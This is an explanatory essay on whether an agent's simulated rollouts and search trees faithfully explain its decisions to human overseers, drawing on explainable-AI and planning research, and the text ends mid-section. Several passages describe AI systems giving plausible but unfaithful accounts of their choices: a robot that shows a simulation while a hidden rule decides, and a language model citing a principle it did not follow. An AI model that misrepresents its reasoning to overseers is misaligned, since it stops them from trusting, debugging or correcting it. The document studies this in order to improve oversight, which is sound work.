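# Can an agent's own action rollouts serve as faithful explanations to human overseers?

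## Rollouts, rationales and the meaning of faithfulness

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a computer. Some agents choose by simulating what would probably follow from each of several options and taking the one whose predicted future looks best. A rollout is a simulated sequence of actions and predicted states, produced before the agent acts. Since the rollouts already exist when the agent acts, its designers can show them to an overseer (a person who must approve, correct, stop or audit the agent) as an explanation of the choice. They can also have a program write a reason afterwards. Which of the two gives the overseer a truer picture is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what "true" means here.

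Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork in a hospital. The trip to the ward normally takes 40 seconds by the left corridor and 55 by the right. The robot has a world model, a component that predicts what follows from an action, which engineers can write by hand or train on recorded data. The robot uses this model to simulate both trips. On the left, the model predicts that a cleaning cart will come out of a side room and block the way for a minute, lengthening the trip to 100 seconds. On the right, it predicts nothing unusual. The robot turns right. The two simulated trips are its rollouts. Its plan is the sequence of actions it has selected, "turn right, go straight, stop at the third door", which may or may not come with predicted states.

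Many agents choose actions without simulating the outcomes. Every agent has a policy, the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. That rule can be a neural network that maps a camera image directly to "turn right" without simulating either corridor.

If a nurse asks why the robot turned right, its designers could display the rollouts, or they could attach a text generator that receives the camera image and the action and writes, "I turned right because the left corridor looked busy." That sentence is a post-hoc rationale, a reason generated for an action by a process that did not take part in choosing it. The rationale happens to be roughly correct here, but the generator would have produced one just as readily if the robot had chosen its direction at random.

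### Reasons composed afterwards

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, who developed rationale generation, were open about this. Their 2017 paper, *Rationalization*, used a program that plays *Frogger*, the arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, producing 225 pairs of actions and remarks. The team wrote a grammar that imitated the remarks, used it to produce sentences for every situation in the game, and trained a translation network to turn game states and actions into English. Fifty-three adults then watched videos of three robots moving identically through a redecorated version of the game. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. The rationalizing robot received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, a preference that can only have come from the differences in what the robots said or displayed.

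For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the synthetic sentences with players' own explanations. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while a microphone recorded the player's reason. The team built two generators that differed only in their input. One saw a seven-by-seven window around the frog, about as much as a simple learning agent needs to play well, and the other saw the whole board. For the same step to the right, the narrow-view generator wrote about avoiding cars to the left and in front, while the whole-board generator wrote about staying central to have more time to react. Ehsan and colleagues state that such rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". They accept this limitation in exchange for speed and for language that non-experts can follow, and they suggest adding other methods where someone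 needs a technical account.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify its output after the fact. The controller in the study turned dashcam images into acceleration and steering, using an attention map that assigned weights to regions of the image. Two versions of the text generator were tied to this map to make their explanations introspective. The strongly aligned version used the controller's map directly, while the weakly aligned version had its own map, and training penalised differences between the two. A third version, which produced rationalizations, had no tie to the controller's map. In one clip where the controller attended to a vehicle ahead, the aligned generators described the car in front as moving slowly, while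 the rationalizing generator described it as turning right.

People barely noticed the difference between the versions. Three judges rated explanations for each of 250 clips, and a majority accepted 66.0% (165 clips) from the weakly aligned version, 64.0% (160) from the rationalizing version and 62.4% (156) from the strongly aligned version, which has the tightest link to the controller. The judges were rating whether a sentence correctly explained the clip, which depends more on what happened on the road than on how the controller worked. The training sentences also reflected the road more than the controller, because they came from annotators who watched recorded drives and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are rationalizations too, and that regions with high attention need not affect what the controller does.

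### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the agent's decision, and plausible if it convinces the reader, whether or not it is true of the agent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) helped make this definition of faithfulness standard. The paper argues that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because a person who could recognise the agent's true reasoning would not need the explanation.

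An explanation can help people perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents what drove the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. A competent agent's explanations may also be unfaithful. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) reports that in language models, task accuracy is largely unrelated to how well the features cited in an explanation match the features behind the decision.

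"Reasoning process" remains a loose phrase. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make it more precise for chains of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. It requires that the steps matter, so that negating one can change the answer, that the conclusion depend on them, that the account include every critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound by ordinary standards. The last condition fits awkwardly, as the paper partly concedes, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account would then show bad reasoning. For rollouts, it seems better to drop this condition and judge the quality of the prediction separately.

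### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

Work on language models has produced another distinction that also applies to robots. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, call an explanation explanatorily faithful if it reflects the factors behind the decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on the generated reasoning itself. A post-hoc rationale cannot meet this requirement because it comes after the decision, but it may still name the right factors.

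Researchers test explanatory faithfulness by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the basic recipe: insert a word, see whether the decision changes, and see whether the new explanation mentions the word. A model could pass by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Siegel and colleagues close this loophole by asking whether influential words get more mentions than idle ones. They measure influence as the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

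TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In one example, the model had to say whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage supports the claim that the horses are scrawny. It gave "neutral" a probability of 75%. When the team inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the probability of "contradiction" rose from 24% to 94%, a distance of 0.70, and the model's explanation mentioned joy. The team repeated this with many insertions and measured the correlation between how much a word changed the prediction and whether the explanation mentioned it. For the largest Llama 2 model, when it explained its answers after giving them, the correlation was 0.41 on this kind of task. It was 0.08 on common-sense questions, because the explanations repeated so much of the question that a mention carried almost no information.

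Rationales can therefore be informative, and more recent evidence is kinder to them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked how much an explanation helps an observer to predict the model's answer to a similar question. Five other language models served as observers and guessed with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

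(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models, the gain in observers' predictions from reading a model's explanations ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, but 5–15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, staying on course killed four men and swerving killed four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

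None of these input tests shows that an explanation played any part in the decision. Testing that requires editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that such an edit tests how the model decides, not how it explains an answer already fixed.

### Three tests for a rollout

A rollout commits the agent to more than a sentence does, because it contains a reason, a course of action and a forecast, each of which can be false on its own.

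- **Causal faithfulness:** the content of the explanation helped determine the action, so changing it would change the action.
- **Behavioural match:** the agent goes on to do what the explanation shows.
- **Outcome accuracy:** the world responds as the explanation predicts.

The causal test for the hospital robot depends on the predicted delay on the left, d seconds. The robot should turn right whenever 40 + d is more than 55, that is, whenever d exceeds 15. The rollout shows d = 60. If we delete the cart from the rollout, a robot that uses its rollouts will turn left, and one that still turns right is basing its choice on something else. If we only cut the delay to 30 seconds, the robot should still turn right because 30 exceeds 15, so that result isn't evidence against the rollout's faithfulness.

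| At the fork | Causal faithfulness | Behavioural match | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted cart decides the choice. The robot goes right as shown. No cart ever appears on the left. | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| A fixed rule sends the robot right whenever it carries medicine, and the simulation runs only for the display. The robot goes right, and a cart does block the left corridor. | Fails | Holds | Holds |
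| The predicted cart decides the choice and duly appears. Halfway down the right corridor the robot computes a new plan and takes a lift instead. | Holds | Fails | Holds for the left corridor |

The robot that avoids an imaginary cart displays a faithful explanation of its mistake. The medicine robot is more worrying because everything a bystander can check is correct. Its display will mislead the first time the world model predicts a blockage on the right while the robot is carrying medicine. Wang (2026) warns of the same problem in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, where language models explain human choices. A model that predicts well and gives persuasive rationales can seem to explain a choice without tracking what produced it. The rollout of the robot that takes the lift was the real reason for its turn, but it was a poor guide to the rest of the trip because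 replanning replaced the displayed plan with a new one.

### What an overseer needs to know

People want explanations for different purposes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists learning, verifying, teaching, assigning blame and persuading. The balance between the three tests depends on the purpose. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) adds that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust.

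Someone who approves a single trip mostly needs behavioural match and outcome accuracy, meaning that the robot will go where the screen shows and the way will be clear. The medicine robot would do no harm on that one trip. But someone who gives standing permission for a hundred trips has to extrapolate from a few displays to situations nobody has seen, and that extrapolation is only as reliable as the link between display and decision.

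An engineer debugging the robot needs causal faithfulness most. If a false prediction caused the turn, finding it is useful because retraining the world model will fix the behaviour. Retraining will not change the medicine robot's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the car's written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text will look for a detection failure when the fault is in classification.

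An auditor comes even later, when the logs show what the robot did and it is known what happened around it. The auditor still needs to find out whether the robot acted on the prediction in the file, because responsibility may depend on it. If the robot swerved because it wrongly expected a cart, the fault may lie with the supplier of the world model, but if it swerved because of a hidden rule, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the rule.

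### The case for rollouts, and the case against trusting them

A rollout's main advantage is its timing. If the robot saved it before turning, later events cannot have influenced it. A rollout is also specific enough to check. Someone can look for a cart, a side room and a sixty-second delay, whereas "the left corridor looked busy" would be hard to disprove on almost any morning. Finally, a rollout meets the minimum condition for causal faithfulness, which no post-hoc rationale can meet.

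A rollout or rationale can come before an action without causing it. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found driving models that planned about equally well after the decision in their written reasoning was replaced with a contradictory one. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof; attention maps once had that reputation but have lost much of it. Even a rollout that did influence the choice may be one of thousands, and showing one flattering example would not meet the demand for completeness. Siegel and colleagues also note that a model might use its written reasoning in ways that human readers do not. Similarly, a predicted image could steer a robot through some detail that no viewer would notice.

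Checking rollouts against events also tests less than it first appears to. Once the robot has turned right, overseers can use its camera to check the rollout for the right-hand corridor. But the robot chose right because it predicted that the cart would come down the left corridor, and unless somebody is there, nobody will find out whether the cart came.

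## Search trees as explanations of a planner's choice

The robot at the fork compared only two rollouts, so a nurse could look at both. A planner that plays chess or dispatches buses may simulate thousands of futures before each decision. It stores them in a search tree, where each node is a state and each branch is an action that leads to another state. Nobody can read such a tree in full, so the display's designer has to choose which part to show, and the part that seems to explain the decision may not be what led to it. Researchers call work on this problem explainable search.

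### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses

The game-playing program AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree one simulation at a time. The search relies on a neural network with two outputs. The *Alphazero Primer*, part of the documentation for the open-source chess program Lc0, describes both. One is a prior, the probability the network assigns to each available action before any simulation. The other is a value, an estimate of how well things will turn out from a given state.

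Suppose the hospital robot has a third option at the fork, a lift, and has time to run 100 simulations. Each value is between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance of reaching the ward on time. Each simulation has four phases, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

In the selection phase the planner starts from the robot's present state and moves down through the tree. At each node it takes the action a with the highest score:

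score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the mean value of the simulations that have taken action a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total number across all actions at that node. P(a) is the network's prior for a, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. An action scores well if its mean value is high, or if its prior is high and the planner has rarely tried it.

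When the planner reaches an action that it has not yet tried from that node, the world model predicts the resulting state and the planner adds it to the tree. That is expansion. For evaluation, the network estimates the value of the new state. (Older versions play random moves to the end of the game and use the result.) Backup then carries this estimate, G, to every action on the path. Each action gains one visit, and its mean becomes

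(n · Q + G) / (n + 1)

This update comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

After the last simulation the planner normally takes the action with the most visits at the root, although *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) notes that other rules exist. With c = 1, the robot's search might end like this:

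| Action | Visits | Mean value | Prior | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right corridor | 70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.770 |
| Left corridor | 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.773 |
| Lift | 10 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.772 |

The robot turns right because 70 simulations went that way. The scores in the last column are almost equal because the planner always tries the action with the highest score next, and each visit shrinks that action's exploration bonus. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows the scores getting closer in this way as a search proceeds. Left now has the highest score, so simulation 101 would go left. The score determines only which action the planner simulates next, so a screen that presented it as the reason for the turn would point to the left corridor when the robot is turning right.

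### What the most visited path leaves out

The obvious summary of such a tree is the path that follows the most visited action at every node. Suppose that 30 of the 70 simulations that turned right then took the straight route to the third door, with a mean value of 0.80. The other 40 took slower routes after the turn and averaged 0.625. The mean for turning right is therefore (30 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.625) / 70 = 0.70, as in the table. An overseer shown only the most visited path sees 30 of the 100 simulations, and none of those that tested the left corridor or the lift.

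Without the 30 simulations of the displayed path, the right corridor would still have 40 visits, twice as many as the left, so the robot would still turn right. However, the right corridor's mean would drop to 0.625, slightly below the left corridor's 0.63. A stricter test would run the search again, because early results steer later simulations. The displayed path contributed to the choice, but the full set of visit counts determined it, and those counts depend partly on things that no path can display.

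One of these is the prior. If all three actions had the same mean value, the formula would still spread the visits in proportion to the priors, roughly 50, 30 and 20, and the robot would turn right only because the network favoured that corridor from the start. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) makes the relation exact. The shares of visits approximate the distribution y over actions that maximises

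Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

where KL measures how far y departs from the prior. The weight λ equals c√N / (A + N) for A actions. It is 0.097 for the robot's 100 simulations and would be 0.010 for 10,000. The less an agent searches, therefore, the more its choice reflects a prior for which it has no simulated future to show.

Visit counts also lag behind what the search has found. If simulation 101 turned right and ended at a locked door with a value of 0, the right corridor's mean would fall only from 0.70 to 0.69, and its visit count would rise to 71. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes the same effect in play: when the program finds a strong reply to its most visited move late in the search, that move's value falls quickly, but it remains the most visited for a while. Picking the move with the highest mean isn't safe either, because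 values based on few visits are often too high.

Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, give an example from the board game Gomoku. Their program chose a move with an estimated win probability of 54.91%, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, one of them by 45 percentage points. According to the program's written explanation, the move "was not chosen based on that metric" but because of an additional statistic, which scores a move using every simulation that includes it, early or late. Quoting only the 54.91% would have been accurate but would not have explained the choice.

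Some agents add randomness after the search. During training, MuZero draws its action at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts raised to the power 1/T, where T falls as training proceeds. At T = 1, the hospital robot would turn left 20% of the time. At T = 0.25, it would turn right 99.3% of the time. If it turns left at T = 1, the tree explains why left had a 20% chance, but the draw itself was random.

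### Minimax and the tree as a certificate

Depth-limited minimax, the classic method of chess programs, expands the tree to a fixed depth, gives each leaf a value, and works backwards without averaging, assuming that the player will always pick the highest value and the opponent the lowest. In a small example from *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning and search in games, the player has two moves and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to leaves worth 3 and 6, so the opponent will choose the 3. The first reply to the second move leads to a leaf worth 2. The program can stop searching there and play the first move, because the opponent can limit the player to 2 or less after the second move, whatever the last leaf is worth.

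The expected line of play ends at one leaf, the 3. Justifying the move takes three leaves, because the 6 shows that the opponent has no better reply to the first move and the 2 shows that the second move is worse. The textbook calls the smallest part of a tree that proves its result the critical tree. With w actions at each node and d levels, it has

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves. For ten actions and six levels that is 1,999 leaves out of a million, and a display of the expected line would show one of them.

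With minimax, an overseer can at least work out which leaves mattered. Raising the leaf value of 6 to 60 changes nothing, but lowering it to 1 reduces the first move's value to 1, and the choice then depends on the leaf that the program skipped. In Monte Carlo tree search, every simulation changes an average and affects where later simulations go, so an overseer can't isolate the part of the tree that determined the choice as cleanly.

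A complete minimax tree lets anyone who accepts the predicted states, the list of actions considered and the leaf values redo the arithmetic and arrive at the same move. It doesn't show that those inputs are correct. In a traditional program, a reader can break a leaf's value down into a weighted sum of features such as material and mobility, but a neural network returns only a number. Minimax doesn't protect against errors in these values either. Repeatedly picking the highest and lowest values tends to amplify errors, although *Learning to Play* adds that deeper search seldom does harm in practice.

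A full log of a Monte Carlo search would allow a similar replay, but this would confirm only that the procedure yields 70, 20 and 10 visits. It would not prove that right is the best turn, even under the robot's own model, because the method guarantees finding the best turn only as the number of simulations grows without limit. Some versions of the search also record proven results. In one position in the board game Breakthrough, Kowalski and colleagues' program chose a move with a mean score of only 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1. The search had proved that the move wins in two turns, and the explanation rightly gives this proof as the reason for the choice.

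### Tug of War

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* whether people can find errors in such a tree. Their agent plays Tug of War, a strategy game their lab built on the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has a top and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings, which produce three types of unit that march and fight on their own. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If no base has been destroyed after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

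Before each purchase, the agent builds a minimax tree two rounds deep. A learned ranker keeps 20 of the agent's possible purchases and 10 of the enemy's for the first round, then 5 and 3 for the second, which allows 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 leaves. A learned world model predicts the state after each pair of purchases, and a learned value function estimates the chance of winning from each leaf. The states consist of things a player can read, such as the health of each base and the number of units in each stretch of lane. A player could not inspect MuZero's trees this way, because their nodes are internal codes with no assigned meaning.

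Lam and colleagues call the tree "a sound certificate of the decision" but doubt that anyone could fully understand it. They propose checking the individual predictions instead. The minimax arithmetic is sound, so any bad move must come from one of the learned parts. The certificate covers only the purchases that the ranker kept, out of as many as tens of thousands.

Three of the system's main developers and two of the agent's principal designers did the checking. They spent about four hours, over several sessions, on 13 games the agent had lost. The interface first showed the best minimax path, and the team expanded alternatives from there. They learned little from early rounds because almost every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They had more success just before sudden drops in the estimate, and in rounds where the estimates varied visibly between purchases.

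Several of the errors broke basic rules of the game. A badly damaged base regained health from one round to the next, although damage in Tug of War is permanent. The enemy had two Immortal units but no building that could have produced them. In a round when both players bought only in the top lane, the predicted number of units in the bottom lane depended on what they bought. One tree continued past the end of the game. The agent's base had almost no health left, but the model predicted another round, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning from it. The search passed that value back to the root and ranked a losing purchase above an arguably better one. The value function also predicted victory in the top lane for one future and in the bottom lane for a nearly identical one.

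A rationale generator given only the screen and the purchase could not have reported any of this. The errors did not necessarily show in the purchases. Once the team had described an error, it could search for others like it. A script searched six lost games for rising base health and found it shortly before the defeat in four.

This is good evidence that the people who built an agent can find faults in its tree, but of little else. No control group searched the same replays without the tree, so it is unclear how much the tree helped. The study also had no outside users, and an overseer who hadn't written the code might not have known where to look. The team examined only defeats and did not test whether correcting a prediction would have changed a purchase.

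In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) turned the scripts into a tool that checks every tree in a game against a rule. They gave it to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the agent. After a half-hour tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules. The team judged 98 of them sound and 16 mistaken, and considered the other 12 reasonable grounds for suspicion. This study had no control group either.

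The developers also applied their own rules to one lost game and found that 26,540 of its 103,520 predicted transitions raised the health of the enemy's top base, which is impossible. Yet the same agent won 80% to 90% of its games against opponents that did not plan. Both can be true because a minimax choice depends only on the critical tree, and the count does not separate errors there from errors in branches that could not have affected the purchase. A tree with many false predictions can still be causally faithful, like the rollout with the imaginary cart.

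### From the tree to a sentence

The seven students used a query tool, but a more typical overseer, such as a bus dispatcher, will want an answer in words. Several groups have built programs that derive such answers from the search tree.

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, worked on paratransit, where a planner assigns each passenger who requests a ride to one of several vehicles. The dispatcher fills in a template question, such as whether a certain passenger will arrive too late. The program translates it into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. The letter A in this language means "on every branch" and G means "at every point", so the formula

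AG(t_est ≤ t_p + t_a)

holds if, throughout every simulated future, the estimated time t_est stays within the requested time t_p plus an allowance t_a. The program checks the formula at each node, collects the violations and inserts the results into a prepared text. One sample answer says that the planner simulated about 150 futures, that the expected delay averages 23 minutes and ranges from 19 to 27, and that the vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases.

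These figures come from the tree, but the 10% is easy to misread as a probability. It is a share of the nodes that the search expanded, and the search by design expands promising branches more than others. Such a share equals a probability only if the simulated futures are a fair sample of what could happen. Another of the team's templates nevertheless presents such a share as "a 50% chance" of delay.

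The explanation also depends on the choice of formula. The planner maximises a weighted sum of requests served and punctuality, whereas the explainer checks conditions that its designers picked. When a dispatcher asks why another vehicle didn't get the passenger, the explainer looks first for a broken rule, such as exceeded capacity, and then for lateness. It may correctly report that the other vehicle would have been late, even though the planner scored that vehicle lower mostly for another reason.

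An and colleagues tested the explainer in a survey of 82 people, about 40% of whom knew nothing of Monte Carlo tree search. For five routing scenarios, participants saw a map, a drawing of the search tree and the written explanation, and rated each from 1 to 5. The text scored highest for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability, even among people who knew the algorithm. The drawing of the tree scored lower than the map on understandability and satisfaction. Showing people a faithful record is not enough if they find it unreadable. But the ratings measure plausibility, since no participant had to spot a bad assignment. The survey also didn't include a fluent explanation written without access to the tree, so the participants may simply have preferred prose.

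*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LogiEx, which lets dispatchers phrase their questions freely instead of using rigid templates. A language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes the logic for it. Ordinary code evaluates that logic on the tree, and a language model then puts the result into words. The team prepared 620 questions with reference answers and scored the output with FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. On a single try, Llama 3.1 passed 25.8% of the time when it answered directly and 67.9% as part of LogiEx. A version of GPT-4 rose from 42.3% to 72.1%. Computing the evidence outside the language model evidently helps a great deal, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed with either model.

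*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) drops the logic because experts have to rewrite it for every new task. Instead, a language model, Llama 3.3, identifies what a question refers to and composes the answer from the recorded visits, values and risks. The test used FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Across 21 questions, the model correctly identified the type of question in 18 cases, the state in 20, the path in 19 and the action in only 15. A hand-written rule, with a person in the loop, correctly judged every time whether the tree held enough evidence. The researchers then checked whether each answer mentioned the agent's decision, a risk figure and the action asked about, and 15 answers mentioned all three.

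One of the model's published answers shows how little such a check can guarantee. According to the answer, the agent chose Left because it had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits, and rejected Down and Right because of their high risk rates, 34.1% and 60.0%. A few lines later, the same answer lists the risk rates as 58.4% for Left, 78.4% for Down and 60.0% for Right. If Down's rate is 34.1%, it was the safest of the three, and the agent can't have rejected it for its high risk. If the rate is 78.4%, the stated reason is possible, but the answer cites the wrong figure for it.

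The tree itself may be sound. It produced the move, and the contradiction appeared only when a language model put the record into words. The answer is a post-hoc rationale, although the model had far better material than the rationale generators for *Frogger*. The answer passes a keyword check because it contains a risk figure. Lu and colleagues criticise it for its length and for omitting one available action, but they do not mention the two rates. The answer gives a visit count only for Left, so a reader cannot tell whether counts or averages determined the choice. It also offers no evidence that the agent weighed risk separately from value.

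The saved tree does make such mistakes detectable. A program could compare every number in the answer with the node it describes, or insert the numbers itself and leave only the wording to the language model. Checking a stated reason for the planner's choice is harder, since that requires knowing which of the recorded quantities the planner used to choose.

### Growing the tree to answer a question

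People often ask about the branches that the planner explored least, because those are the options it rejected. The explainers built by An and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues handle these questions with targeted expansion, running more simulations from the node in question and answering from the enlarged tree. In the paratransit survey, respondents rated these answers highest on average for conveying how accurate the planner is, at 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.98 and 3.96 for the other two types. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate their expansion step separately.

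The extra simulations give the overseer more information about the options, but they played no part in the decision. Suppose the nurse asks about the left corridor, and the explainer adds 80 simulations there with a mean value of 0.74. The corridor's overall mean rises from 0.63 to 0.72, above the 0.70 for the right. The planner therefore made the turn because it had tried the left corridor only 20 times and underestimated its value. An explainer that uses only the enlarged tree could not give that explanation, and might look for some other fault in the left corridor to justify the turn.

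The new result is still useful if it arrives in time to act on. The paratransit program takes questions after the planner chooses an assignment but before the assignment takes effect, so a dispatcher could overrule the choice. For an audit months later, the explainer has to keep the original 20 simulations separate from the 80 it added.

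## Errors in the model that generates the rollout

An explainer can report every number in a search tree correctly and still mislead, because the tree consists of predictions that may be wrong. The Tug of War agent, for example, wrongly predicted that damaged bases would regain health, and its search used those predictions. When an agent learns its world model from data, the training method affects which errors a rollout contains and whether a person could notice them.

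### What MuZero's hidden states represent

MuZero learns to play without receiving the rules. One network turns the current observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A third reads a value and a policy (the prior of the tree search) from each hidden state. To train all three, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the recorded actions through the model for five steps, and reduces the sum

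Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), over steps k = 0 to 5

along with a small penalty on large network weights. The targets are the rewards the agent received, the value that the game or a later search returned, and the share of visits each action got in the search. No term compares a hidden state with the board or the screen. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* is explicit that hidden states need not match the true state or hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. In effect, the agent is free to make up its own version of the game's rules, as long as planning with them works.

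Suppose engineers trained the hospital robot this way. A cleaning cart and a patient's bed might each block the left corridor for a minute. Both cause the same delay and call for the same response, so the model can be trained successfully without distinguishing them, and one hidden state can stand for either. The engineers could add a network that turns hidden states into pictures, but the hidden state wouldn't determine whether to draw a cart or a bed. If the network drew a sharp picture of a cart, that detail would come from the added network, and the planner would have used only the delay. The rollout could still be causally faithful, provided the display showed "about 60 seconds lost" and no cart.

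### Accuracy for unfamiliar plans

A model with meaningless hidden states could still predict the right total reward for every plan. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how close MuZero comes to this. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards r that the game gave with the rewards u that the model predicted:

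error = |Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ uₖ|, over steps k = 0 to h − 1

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

For the agent's usual behaviour, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with h, even within the five or ten steps that training had covered. The team then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models saved early in training were also inaccurate for the policies the same agents learned later. This was clear in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less so in Breakout, possibly because five steps there are too few for the rewards to differ.

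In another experiment, He and colleagues measured how these errors affect planning. They replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model's own predictions, and replaced the prior with a uniform one, which treats all actions alike. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the game's true rules. MuZero's usual prior reduced the damage by keeping the search close to actions the agent often took, where the model was more accurate.

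This protects the agent's play, but it doesn't help an overseer who asks about a rejected option. The agent seldom took that option in training, so the model has little data on what would have followed. The branch an overseer would check to see why the agent didn't take the lift may therefore be the least accurate in the tree.

MuZero's model can do better than it did in the three test games, which are simple. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports that in Go, search with the learned model matched search with the true rules, even with about a hundred times as much thinking time per move as in training. In Atari games, adding simulations stopped helping at around 100. The agent also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without lookahead.

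### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Rollouts can be too optimistic even if the model's errors average out to zero, because the planner picks the plan with the best forecast. Suppose it scores n plans that are in fact equally good. Each score is the true value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner takes the highest score, so the chosen plan carries the largest of n errors. The probability that all n errors lie below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its mean is

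Eₙ = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density.

| Plans scored | Average overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations | Probability that the chosen plan is overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | almost 100% |

If the hospital robot's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the route that looks fastest among ten equally fast routes will, on average, look about 15 seconds faster than it is. Among a hundred routes, the average overestimate is about 25 seconds. Real differences between the routes reduce this effect, because the planner's choice then depends partly on which route is actually faster. If the true travel times also have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the average overestimate for ten routes falls to about 11 seconds.

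Correlated errors also reduce the overestimate due to selection. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error has a part shared by all plans and a part of its own with standard deviation √(1 − ρ). The shared part shifts all scores equally and can't affect the choice, so the overestimate is √(1 − ρ) · Eₙ. With ρ = 0.75 and ten plans, that is 0.77. But the shared error remains in the forecast. A model that places a table 3 cm too high will mispredict every grasp on it, and comparing the plans won't reveal the error.

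Designers can correct for selection by shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average m of comparable plans:

corrected score = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (score − m)

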